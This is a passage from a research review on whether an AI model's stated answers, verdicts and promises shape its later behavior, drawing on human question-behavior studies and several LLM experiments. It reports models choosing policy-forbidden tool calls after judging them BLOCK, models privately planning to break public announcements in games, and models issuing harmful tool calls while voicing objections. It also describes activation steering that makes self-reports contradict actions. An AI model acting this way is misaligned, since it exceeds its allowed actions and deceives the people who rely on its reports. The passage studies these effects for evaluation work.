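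Wood's team doesn't appear to have answered the commentary directly. The closest thing to a reply is an analysis by Wilding and colleagues, who included most of Wood's team, and it largely supports the critics. Studies with a low risk of bias averaged 0.07, compared with 0.20 for the others. Randomized controlled trials also averaged 0.07, and studies classed as non-randomized averaged 0.20. Randomization can't fully explain the difference, though, because Spangenberg and colleagues and Van Steen and colleagues both required random assignment and still found averages of 0.28 and 0.26.

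Wilding and colleagues also identified a more specific source of inflated results. In seven studies that analyzed their data both ways, the average effect was 0.08 when counting everyone who was sent a questionnaire and 0.42 when counting only those who followed the procedure, for instance by filling it in. People who return a form about screening are probably keener on screening than people who don't, so the second analysis partly compares keen people with everyone. Wood and colleagues used the more conservative figures where a study gave both, so this mistake doesn't explain their 0.24.

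Some critics suggest that participants guess what the researchers want and act accordingly. Wilding and colleagues think this is unlikely, because most studies hide their purpose and some find an effect on blood donation, which they doubt people would do just to please researchers.

### Does it depend on the behavior, the wording and the delay?

Defenders can accept that the average effect is small and still argue that the right question about the right behavior has a large effect. The differences between behaviors are too big to be chance. Wilding and colleagues found average effects of 0.61 for flossing, 0.41 for health assessments and 0.18 for purchases, but 0.06 for giving blood and 0.01 for screening.

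The largest of these figures rest on very little data. Wilding and colleagues had three tests of flossing, and Miles and colleagues had two, with about 160 people between them. For health checks, Miles and colleagues included the preregistered trial of 8,083 people, and their average was 0.27, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.62. The effect also doesn't vary consistently with people's experience of the behavior. One blood-donation study found an effect among experienced donors and a later one found none among novices, while questions about buying a computer had more effect on people who had never owned one.

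The evidence on wording is also inconsistent. Prediction questions had larger effects than intention questions in the Wood analysis, but the two were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.23, in the tests that Wilding and colleagues assembled. Some experiments found that an intention phrased as a question ("Will I?") changed behavior more than one phrased as a statement ("I will"). But in a study of lapsed blood donors, both versions raised donations, with no significant difference between them.

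Other claims about small changes in wording have replicated poorly. Huber and Fang discuss an influential study in which messages about being "a voter" raised turnout much more than messages about voting. Two large replications found no such effect.

A well-known claim about honesty pledges, similar to this one, failed to replicate. In 2012, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a promise of honesty at the top rather than the bottom. In 2020, the same team and other researchers published new experiments, including a large direct replication, in which the position of the signature made no difference. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after outside researchers showed that someone had fabricated data in its field experiment with a car insurer. The disputed claim was about where people sign, not whether making a commitment is better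 than making none. But for years people cited the finding as proof that a well-timed commitment changes conduct, and it sounded at least as plausible as the question-behavior effect does.

Delay looks like the most promising of the three factors. Wood and colleagues, and later Wilding and colleagues, found smaller effects when more time passed between question and action. Spangenberg and colleagues found that the correlation fell from 0.19 with no delay to 0.12 after more than six months, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. All three teams compared results across different studies, so they couldn't cleanly separate the effect of delay from that of the laboratory setting. Wood and colleagues knew of only a handful of studies that had measured the same behavior at several points in time, and their results conflicted.

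A well-supported mechanism would let researchers predict which questions should work. Wilding and colleagues reanalyzed the Wood data to test the dissonance account again. This time, the discomfort people would probably feel about breaking their word did help predict the size of the effect, but more discomfort went with smaller effects, the opposite of what the account predicts. The team then found combinations of factors through which dissonance could still play a role, such as a larger effect for difficult actions when the expected discomfort was extreme. Those patterns might be real, but the team found them by searching data that had already failed to support the simpler prediction.

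The human evidence supports a small average effect, perhaps around d = 0.07 in the better-controlled studies, though the preregistered health trials are compatible with no effect. Some questions may have a much larger effect and some may backfire, but nobody can yet reliably predict which. Because the mechanism is unsettled, there is little basis for assuming either way whether the effect occurs in language models.

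## The case that a language model's own answers steer what it does next

Researchers who study voters can choose whom to ask about their plans to vote, but not how those people answer. People who say yes differ from people who say no, so it is hard to separate the effect of giving an answer from the effect of those existing differences.

Armstrong tested language models and avoided this problem by setting the first answer to Yes or No, then checking whether it influenced the next one. The questions concerned 120 familiar things in four groups of 30: activities such as chess, foods such as tomatoes, animals such as penguins, and social groups such as politicians. Each group had its own six questions, such as whether chess is a sport, is physically demanding or is mainly a hobby. Pairing two different questions in either order gives 30 pairs for each thing and 3,600 overall.

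Each conversation began with a system prompt, an opening instruction that sets the model's role. It told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey, using only Yes or No. Then came the first question, the inserted Yes or No, and the second question. Nothing in the conversation asked for consistency. The outcome was the *coupling*, the difference that the first answer makes to the log-odds of Yes on the second question:

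coupling = (log-odds of a second Yes, after a first Yes) − (log-odds of a second Yes, after a first No)

Suppose a model is asked first whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. With invented numbers, the log-odds of a Yes to the second question might be −0.5 if the first answer was No and +0.7 if it was Yes. The coupling is the difference, 0.7 − (−0.5) = 1.2. Changing the first answer from No to Yes raises the chance of a Yes to the second question from 38% to 67%.

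A coupling can also be negative without the model contradicting itself. Someone who has just called a tomato a fruit may be less willing to call it a vegetable, so a first Yes makes a second Yes less likely. Positive and negative couplings both count as influence, and a coupling of zero means that the first answer made no difference.

For a typical model among the 22, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second Yes by an average of 9 percentage points, up or down. The average was between 6 and 22 points in every model except the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, where it was 71. In that model, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely in every pair, which looks more like repeating the last word than holding a consistent opinion.

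The influence often leaves the final answer unchanged, which these averages don't show. In about two thirds of the pairs, the instruction-tuned models gave one answer to the second question at least 99% probability when asked that question alone. A coupling of 1.2 would raise a probability of 99.3% to 99.8%, a change too small to notice from reading the model's replies.

### What the answer leaves behind

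All 22 models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, read their activations and edit them as they run. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers. Armstrong recorded the list for the first answer when it was Yes and again when it was No, then subtracted one from the other. The result is that question's *commitment direction*, which is how the model's internal state differs depending on which answer it has supposedly given.

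If these directions carry the influence, questions with similar directions should affect each other differently from questions with dissimilar ones. The similarity of two questions' directions did predict their coupling, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. Armstrong calculated each direction from a conversation containing only that question, so the prediction didn't rely on data about how the two questions interact. It also held after controlling for how similarly the questions were worded. Models with the same architecture but random weights showed almost no such relationship in 10 of 12 cases.

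Removing the direction gives stronger evidence because it tests whether the direction causes the effect. Armstrong averaged the questions' directions into a single shared one. Across a band of layers, he then set each token's value along that direction to the average value in ordinary text and left the rest of the activations unchanged. If the first answer affects the second through this direction, the model should now give nearly the same second answer in the Yes and No conversations. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, including in tests on things not used to find the direction.

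Any edit to a model's activations might disrupt its answers, so Armstrong also removed a random direction from the same layers of the instruction-tuned models, which left 75% to 106% of the coupling. The contrast is the best available evidence that a specific trace of the earlier answer changes the later one.

"Commitment" may still be too narrow a name for that trace. Armstrong checked whether the edit also changed answers to standalone questions, where there was no earlier answer to be consistent with. The gentlest version of the edit, which did not alter the first token of the text, left at least 90% of those answers unchanged in 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. But it left only 66% unchanged in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 60% in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. In such models, the direction seems to partly represent a general tendency to say yes or no.

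### Why a Yes can push towards No

Instruction tuning trains a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to be an assistant that follows instructions. The sample included three base models and tuned versions of each. In the base models, a first Yes usually made a second Yes more likely. After tuning, this was true of only about half the pairs or fewer.

Armstrong traced the change by adding a fixed push along the shared direction, towards Yes, and recording which way the second answer moved.

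| Base model | Pairs with positive coupling, base → tuned | Questions where the push towards Yes backfired, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93% → 48% | 0% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% → 44% | 21% → 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% → 52% | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, later tuned release | 74% → 12% | 0% → 96% |

The results suggest that the first answer influences the second in two stages. The first answer leaves a trace in the activations, and then attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, use that trace to compute the second answer. Tuning can change how the heads use it, so that the same trace of a Yes favors No. Whether a pair's coupling was positive or negative depended mainly on how the push affected the answer to the second question, and hardly at all on the strength of the first answer's trace. Armstrong doesn't identify what in the tuning causes the change,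 and three base models are too few to show how general the change is.

A new system prompt can have the same effect without any further training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the later tuned release of Qwen3-4B, had positive coupling in 12% of pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The ten attention heads that carried the influence under the survey prompt had the opposite effect under the assistant prompt. Armstrong compared the two prompts in six models, and only this one reversed.

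For an evaluator, this means a visible answer can have a large effect on the model without making it more consistent. Saying that it would report a mistake might make an agent more likely to do so under one system prompt and less likely under another. This is a guess, because the first and second answers Armstrong measured were all judgments, such as whether chess is a sport, rather than plans or actions.

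The setting differs from agents' work in other ways. Armstrong inserted every first answer, and cautions that answers a model produces itself may have a different effect. The second question followed immediately, whereas an agent might run dozens of commands between stating a plan and reaching the step the plan concerns. The Qwen3 models, which can reason in writing before they answer, ran with that feature off.

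### Comparing with no question at all

Coupling compares two conversations that both contain the first question, so it doesn't measure the effect of asking that question. If the model in the chess example would say that chess is a sport 90% of the time, its overall chance of then saying that chess is physically demanding is 0.9 × 67% + 0.1 × 38%, or about 64%. If the chance would also have been 64% without the first question, asking it has no effect on the average, despite the large coupling. If the chance would have been 50%, asking raises it by 14 percentage points.

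Experiments on question order supply the missing comparison, because the question asked first is answered without the other in view. Pollsters have long known that question order affects people's answers. Pilsung Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked half the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was, and asked the other half in reverse order. Among respondents asked about each man first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. Among those asked about him second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

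Kang ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that reversed in Armstrong's experiment. The test used 18 pairs of questions: ten from old opinion surveys, three made by swapping the names in such questions, and five newly written. For each order of the questions in a pair, Kang inserted each possible first answer in turn, measured the model's second answer, and weighted the results by how likely the model was to give each first answer. The calculation is the same as in the chess example, but uses measured probabilities.

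Reversing the order of a pair's two questions often had a very large effect. The shifts in the two answers added up to at least 30 percentage points in 14 of the 18 pairs, and to about 50 points or more in all five of the new pairs. In one of the new pairs, the chance of a Yes to one question rose by 99 points when the other question came first.

But large shifts also came from details that should have been irrelevant. In the 13 pairs based on surveys, the model replied with the letter A or B, and Kang repeated the test with the letters swapped. The swap changed the total shift by more than 30 points in 8 of the 13 pairs. In one pair, the total shift from changing the order of the questions was 156 points under one assignment of letters and 5 points under the other.

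These swings are possible because, in 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at most of the points where Kang measured it. A small change in the conversation therefore either left the answer the same or flipped it completely. This makes the shifts poor estimates of how a population of people or models would respond.

The system prompt also mattered here. One pair had a total shift of 1 point when Kang asked for a direct judgment and 100 points when the model had to answer as a survey respondent. So two studies with different questions found that an earlier exchange can strongly affect this model's next answer, and that the system prompt can completely change that effect. Kang tested no other model and makes no claim about models in general.

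### Does it matter whose answer it was?

Armstrong always put the first answer in the model's own turn, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a Yes from the user would have worked as well. Psychologists care about this distinction because, according to theories such as cognitive dissonance, people adjust their attitudes to fit what they themselves have said or done, especially if they did it freely.

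Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether writing an essay changes the opinions that OpenAI's GPT-4o gives afterward. They had the model write 50 essays in favor of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 on the normal distribution. After each essay, they told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay, then asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales. Compared with writing about the normal distribution, writing in his favor raised the ratings by d = 2.2 and writing against him lowered them by d = 1.8.

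Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are many times larger than those in experiments on people, but the comparison overstates the difference. Repeated runs of one model tend to vary much less than different people do, so the same shift in opinion produces a larger d.

The simplest explanation is that any text praising Putin makes further praise more likely, whoever wrote it. Lehr and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it in a second experiment of 900 runs. In some runs, they ordered the model to write either a favorable or a hostile essay. In others, they said it could choose, but mentioned that one kind would be more useful to them. Ratings after favorable and hostile essays differed by d = 3.2 when the model was under orders and by d = 4.2 when it was nominally free to choose. The effect of choice didn't shrink after adjusting for essay quality, as graded by a second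 model. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o behaves as though it had something like a human sense of self, but left open how closely the underlying process resembles the human one.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins and colleagues objected that the effect of choice doesn't require a self, because seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's responses in extreme and unintuitive ways. They also reported that an essay's tone shifts GPT-4o's ratings no matter who wrote the essay. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, and that new data invalidated the critics' evidence.

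The objection weakens the case for a sense of self much more than the case for influence. Both sides agree that an essay in the context changes the later ratings, even when the model is told to ignore it. The effect of choice is harder to interpret because the two conditions used different instructions, which also stay in the context. GPT-4o wrote these essays itself, so the result suggests that answers can have this kind of influence even when an experimenter hasn't inserted them.

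Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested the effect of ownership more directly by keeping the view the same and changing only whose view it was said to be. In their second study, eight models responded to moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, by choosing a position on a seven-point scale between two options. They then presented each dilemma again with a line attributing a different position to the model's own previous answer, to the user or to another AI. They counted a switch when the model gave the attributed position a higher probability than the one it had first favored.

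| Model | Switched, "your previous answer" | Switched, the user's answer | Switched, another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

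Each of the eight models switched to a position at least as often when it was labelled as the model's own as when it was labelled as the user's, and least often, or almost least, when it was labelled as another AI's. GPT-4o was more than five times as likely to adopt the same position when it was labelled as its own rather than another AI's. The label therefore affects which position a model adopts, though Cummins and colleagues may be right that this requires no self, since the label is only more text.

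Wang and Koch also tested which part of the label was responsible for the effect. The sentence began "Note that your previous answer was", so it differed from a neutral statement by including the directive "Note that" and the word "your". They varied these separately on 20 dilemmas in four models. Across the four models combined, removing "your" sharply reduced switching, while removing "Note that" made no clear difference.

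The pattern varied between individual models. The word "your" alone was enough to raise Qwen-3.7-Max's switching rate to 36%, from 10% with the neutral wording. GPT-4o switched in 81% of trials with the full phrase, but in only 24% with "your" alone and 13% with "Note that" alone. Neither part had much effect on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini.

The label had much less effect on the models that Wang and Koch class as newer. They group Phi-4 with the older models in their first study and with the newer ones in this one, so the division is a little loose. If Phi-4 counts as older, the trend has a clear exception. The four most recent models still switched 13% to 41% of the time, far less often than GPT-4o.

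Newer models could still be swayed, but all five switched more often when the line told them to consider a position than when it presented the position as their previous answer. GPT-5.4, for example, switched in 85% of trials in the first case and 12% in the second. The other three models showed the reverse pattern. One possible reason for the newer models' results is that the claim about a previous answer was false and nothing else in the context supported it. Better models may give such a claim little weight yet still be influenced by an answer that does appear in their own turn. The results don't establish whether recent models discount only unsupported claims or all earlier answers, so they don't show that genuine earlier answers have stopped mattering.

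After each switch, Wang and Koch gave the model an argument for its original position. Seven of the models kept the new position in 26% to 47% of cases, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. Wang and Koch compare this to people defending a position they have committed to. But the follow-up was a separate conversation that repeated the planted position in the same words. The statement that caused the switch could also have caused the model to take the new position in the follow-up, without any lasting commitment in between.

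### A prediction that changed the next move

The outcomes so far are all opinions or judgments. Older work studied choices with consequences, in games played for points, although the question researchers added was about the other player. Akata, Schulz and colleagues published *Playing repeated games with large language models* in 2025, but first released their results in 2023, when GPT-4 was new.

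One of their games is called "Battle of the Sexes". Two players each choose football or ballet without knowing the other's choice. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People who play repeatedly often alternate between football and ballet, so each gets their favorite every other round.

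GPT-4 played ten rounds against a simple program that alternated between the two options. It chose its favorite every time, so the players matched in half the rounds. That earns 50 points at these payoffs, while taking turns would have earned 85. The failure persisted when Akata and colleagues renamed the options, changed their order and altered the payoffs.

GPT-4 could nevertheless recognize the pattern, but didn't use it to choose its own moves. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, its predictions were correct from the fifth round onwards. When they showed it the same game as an outside observer, its predictions were correct from the third round onwards.

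So Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the other player's move in each round, then make its own move with that prediction in view. GPT-4 now began taking turns in the fifth round (the sixth in the first version of the paper).

In a later experiment, 195 people played against GPT-4, with about half randomly assigned to a version that predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. In one game, the players coordinated more often when GPT-4 predicted first, and the people scored more points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other, predicting first made mutual cooperation slightly more common but had no detectable effect on people's scores.

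Unlike the others, this experiment has random assignment, a control group that was not asked the question, and choices as its outcome. It shows that asking a model a question before a choice can change what it does. But it is weak evidence that a stated *commitment* changes behavior, because predicting the other player's move also helped GPT-4 solve the problem. Akata and colleagues allowed it only a one-token reply in the ordinary game, so it could not work out that move in writing. They compare their method to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

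A model that already reasons before each move might make the prediction without being told to, so asking for it would add little. Later models differ in how much help they would need. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), a study of several models playing the same game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the final rounds, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to.

Asking GPT-4 for its own next move would be closer to asking people whether they will vote. Stating that move would give it no new information about the other player, so any change in its choices would be easier to attribute to having stated a plan. Akata and colleagues didn't test this, though they suggest that future work could ask models to describe their strategies and compare the descriptions with their moves.

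## The case that what a model says barely governs what it does

Most of the evidence that a model's own answers influence it comes from opinions and judgments, such as whether chess is a sport. Actions might be harder to influence. An agent can judge that an action breaks the rules and still take it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models to find out why.

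Chen and colleagues wrote scenarios about managing code, data and access rights. Each scenario gives the model a task, some facts, a policy and a set of software tools, and comes in two matched prompts. In the judgment prompt, the model answers ALLOW or BLOCK to a proposed tool call. In the action prompt, it chooses its next tool call from a list that includes the proposed call. The researchers focused on cases where the call would work but the policy forbids it, so a model that avoids the call must be responding to the policy.

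The models' answers often didn't match their choices. In 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B answered BLOCK but preferred the forbidden call in 16, Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma3-27B did so in all 60. The verdict and the choice came from separate prompts, so a model's verdict wasn't in its context when it chose.

The models' activations seem to have contained the relevant information when the models chose an action, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that a model stops representing the policy when it switches from judging to acting. Chen and colleagues trained an activation probe on the judgment prompts and applied it to the action prompts. Given one permitted and one forbidden call at random, the probe ranked them correctly 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures come from each model's best layer, so they slightly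 overstate the probe's accuracy.

The other explanation is that the information is present but barely influences the choice. Chen and colleagues tested this by editing the models' activations. They used the judgment prompts to calculate a *judgment direction*, the change that most strongly pushes a model from ALLOW towards BLOCK, and the action prompts to calculate an *action direction*, which pushes a model away from the forbidden call. They then added each direction, at the same strength, to the activations in new action prompts.

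The table shows how much the preference for the forbidden call fell as a result. Preference here means the call's log-probability per token, compared with that of the alternatives. The last column comes from a separate test, explained below.

| Model | Judgment direction | Action direction | Judgment effect as share of action effect | Writing BLOCK instead of ALLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0020 | 0.0951 | 2.1% | 0.132 |
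| Gemma3-27B | −0.0017 | 0.0457 | 3.6% | 0.099 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0007 | 0.0641 | 1.0% | 0.152 |

The judgment direction reliably made models more likely to answer BLOCK, but it barely affected what they preferred to do. In Gemma, its effect on preference was 3.6% of the size of its effect on the answer, and it slightly increased the model's preference for the forbidden call. The ratio stayed below 11% at every strength Chen and colleagues tried.

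The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers built the action direction specifically to change this preference, and almost any direction built for another purpose would change it less. But if the models' actions depended on the same internal judgment that produces the word BLOCK, shifting that judgment should have had much more than a thirtieth or a hundredth of the action direction's effect.

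### When the written verdict changes

Chen and colleagues then put the judgment and the choice into one text, which contained the line "Safety judgment: BLOCK" and, later, a request for a final action. They pushed the model towards BLOCK just before that word. The push strongly affected the model's judgment, but its effect on the later choice was indistinguishable from that of a random push.

In this test, the researchers supplied the word BLOCK themselves and never varied it. The test therefore shows that the internal state behind a verdict has little influence on the action once the written verdict is fixed, but it can't show whether the written verdict itself matters.

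Another test does bear on that, because it pairs each scenario with a twin that is identical except that its policy permits the call. Chen and colleagues copied the model's internal state just before the verdict from one twin into the other, making 120 swaps per model. When they kept the written verdict at BLOCK, the swaps had almost no effect on the choice. They then repeated the swaps but wrote in whichever verdict the model now favored. Most swaps didn't change the verdict, and those also had almost no effect on the choice.

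In Mistral, however, 10 of the 120 swaps flipped the verdict between ALLOW and BLOCK. In those cases, the model's preference shifted by 0.135 towards the choice it favored in the twin scenario, about twice the effect of the action direction in the first test. In the other 110, the shift was −0.0007. So the choice hardly shifted unless the written verdict changed. This exception rests on ten cases that weren't a random sample, and the other models provide almost no comparison, since the verdict flipped once in Qwen and never in Gemma.

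The last column of the table gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues wrote either ALLOW or BLOCK into the action prompt as the safety judgment. In all three models, BLOCK reduced the preference for the forbidden call by more than the action direction had, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a written judgment acts as a new input to the choice, while the internal state that produced it doesn't play the same role there.

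The study therefore supports this section's case less than its title suggests. It is good evidence that a model's internal judgment has little effect on its actions. But a written judgment had a considerable effect, which fits what Armstrong found for written answers to survey questions. An evaluator who asks for a verdict and leaves it in the context is dealing with a written judgment. Like Armstrong's couplings, though, the last column compares one written answer with another. Chen and colleagues had no condition in which they left the verdict out, so the size of the effect of asking remains unknown.

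### Steering reports and choices separately

Risk-taking shows a similar split between what models report and what they do. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models using *activation steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it works. They measured behavior with two games in which a player can pursue more reward at a growing risk of loss, by turning over cards or pumping up a balloon. They measured self-reports with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks. They added the same directions in both settings but kept the questionnaires and games in separate contexts, so the models never saw their own answers while playing.

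Some of the directions came from descriptions of a risk-taking person, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure". These were built in five ways and tried on four models, with two tests of self-reports and two of behavior. They clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations and behavior in none. Other directions came from the choices models made in the games. These changed behavior in all 16 combinations but had only weak and inconsistent effects on self-reports. They also didn't capture a general taste for risk, since a direction built from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other.

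Directions built from instructions, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", initially seemed to affect both. But the instructions also mention large quantities, and a model that leans towards larger numbers will flip more cards whatever its attitude to risk. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of these directions associated with quantities and other surface cues, only 32% of the effect on behavior remained.

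Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a direction that changed self-reports with one that changed behavior. When both pointed towards risk or both towards caution, reports and choices moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed one of the two, reports and choices moved opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. They could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

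This shows that a deliberate intervention can make self-reports and choices stop matching, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The four models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters. The study also doesn't test the effect of asking, because the models acted without an earlier answer in their context. If anything, the result makes such an effect more plausible, since without a shared disposition towards risk shaping both a model's answers and its choices, any match between them within one conversation is more likely to come from the text of the conversation.

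### Promises that the researchers assigned

The studies so far concern judgments and descriptions, but models also often break promises, which should constrain later action more because that is their purpose. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in games where each player announces a move and then privately chooses one. The models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

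The models hadn't made these announcements, however. Each model read in its prompt what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then chose its move. The prompt also included an instruction to maximize its own payout. In one game, three players each have five tokens and decide how many to put into a pool, which grows by half before the players split it equally. Each token returns only half a token to its contributor, so a player always gets the highest payout by contributing nothing, and a model that breaks a promise to contribute is following the instruction in its prompt.

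The 56.6% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a model would break its promises if it ignored them. Shi and colleagues don't report this rate, but it follows from their design, which tested every announcement the model could have made against every relevant combination of announcements from the others. In a game with two options, a model that ignores its own announcement will match it by chance half the time, so it will break 50% of its promises. With six options, it will break five in six, or 83%.

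In three of the games, players have two options. They decide whether to volunteer for a costly task, whether to order an expensive dish when splitting the bill, or whether to go to a bar that is only fun when uncrowded. In the other three, players have six options. They choose how many fish to take from a shared lake, how many tokens to contribute, or how much effort to put into a project that depends on its least committed member. The table shows how often some of the models broke their announcements in three-player groups.

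| Model | Volunteer | Dinner | Bar | Fishing | Tokens | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that ignores its announcement | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 33% | 100% | 52% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 67% | 83% | 55% | 83% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17% | 33% | 100% | 42% | 0% | 3% |

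GPT-5-mini matches the first row exactly, and does so again in groups of four and five. The simplest interpretation is that its announcement made no difference to its move. Its written explanations support this. When it broke a promise, its explanation didn't mention the announcement in 83% of cases, according to a second model that graded the explanations. The figure was 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3-235B.

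Qwen3-30B behaved very differently. In the token game it always kept to its announcement, contributing five tokens when told it had promised five and none when told it had promised none. The researchers chose the announcement, so it must have caused the difference. The model's choices varied more than these figures show, because the figures record the most common of five responses and it gave the same response all five times in only 22% of scenarios. Even so, its assigned promises clearly had a strong effect on its moves.

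The 100% in the bar game also suggests that announcements influence actions, but in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B always stayed home when told in the prompt that they had announced they would go, and always went when told they had announced they would stay home. The test covered only six scenarios per model, but the result resembles the negative couplings that Armstrong measured.

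A model that ignored its promises in all six games would break them 66.7% of the time on average. The nine models broke theirs somewhat less often, averaging 56.6%. The study therefore supports the case well for GPT-5-mini, fairly well for GPT-5, and poorly for models in general.

Because every prompt in the experiment includes an announcement, it can show whether different promises lead to different behavior, but not whether making a promise changes behavior at all.

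### Promises the models planned to break

A model has little reason to keep a promise it didn't make, but Shi and colleagues argued that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. Most of the same team later tested this. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play the same six games in groups of five, for ten rounds. In each round, a model first wrote a private plan for what it would do and what it would tell the others. It then made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements, and chose its move.

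In groups where all five players were the same model, the rate of broken announcements varied so much between games that a single rate doesn't describe any of the models well. It ranged from 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2, from 0% to 62% for Claude and from 10% to 99% for Llama. Claude never broke an announcement in the effort game, where everyone does best by working hard together.

The models had often planned to break their promises, so their moves matched their stated plans but not their promises. The published figures for the two-option games allow a direct comparison of how often the final move matched each.

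| Game | Model | Move matched public announcement | Move matched private plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Dinner | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 99.5% |
| Dinner | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| Bar | GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 61.5% |
| Bar | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| Bar | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4% | 100.0% |
| Volunteer | GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 53.7% |
| Volunteer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.1% | 64.4% |
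| Volunteer | Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3% | 90.5% |

In the dinner game, all three models almost always did what they had privately written. This counts against the broad claim that a model's statements have little to do with its actions, although it is consistent with a narrower claim about only the statements meant for others. The study can't establish that the private plan governed the move. The final prompt showed the model its plan and its announcement again, and the payoffs were the same at every stage, so the model could have either followed its plan or worked out the same best move a second time.

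A model can also become more truthful without changing what it does. In the first round of the dinner game, Claude broke every announcement, and in the second it broke only 6%. Yet the average payoff stayed at about 2.00, which is possible only if all five players order the expensive dish. Claude kept ordering that dish but started announcing that it would. A researcher who tracked only broken announcements might have thought that Claude had changed its orders to match its announcements.

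A model can break a promise without being selfish. In the same game, Llama usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so its groups earned close to the highest payoff that all members could receive equally.

The planning stage may have encouraged the models to say one thing and do another. Shi and colleagues asked what action a model planned to take and, separately, what it would say in public, which suggests that the two could differ. That would be a question-behavior effect, but the experiment could not detect it. The 126 conditions varied the game, the mix of models and the order of speaking, but all of them included the private plan and the public announcement.

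### Pledges and refusals

The games reward broken promises, but most deployed agents are supposed to follow rules. The pledge experiment by Kang and colleagues is closer to that setting. Their models firmly committed to the policy every time, yet 2.9% to 6.2% of runs still broke it. Because the models made the pledge in every run, an evaluator can't use it to tell which runs will break the policy.

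One comparison in the study suggests that something other than the pledge was driving the models' choices. In some runs, Kang and colleagues removed the persona and the invented memories, which described the agent as strict about rules and as having resisted pressure before. The models still pledged just as firmly, scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 every time, but Gemma 4's compliance was 91.2% without this material, compared with 97.1% with it.

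However, a five-point scale may be too coarse to show differences between the pledges. The opening question was also very general, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a question about the specific policy might have produced more varied answers. The other two models showed no clear change in compliance when the persona and memories were removed.

Some models also object to a request while carrying it out. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models software tools and harmful workplace requests, such as setting up a hiring filter that excludes women. Among responses that included a substantive tool call, a second model classified 8.57% as combining a harmful call with a refusal or an ethical objection.

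That is about 1,440 responses out of more than 194,000, or fewer than 1 in 100. The label is also unreliable. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 83 cases, the label was correct for only about two thirds of the responses that had it. The judging model read the final text of each response, which can come after the tool call, so some of the objections may have been written too late to stop the model from acting. The result is a good reason to check tool calls rather than refusals, but it's weak evidence that an earlier refusal has no influence.

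### Why a broken promise isn't a null result

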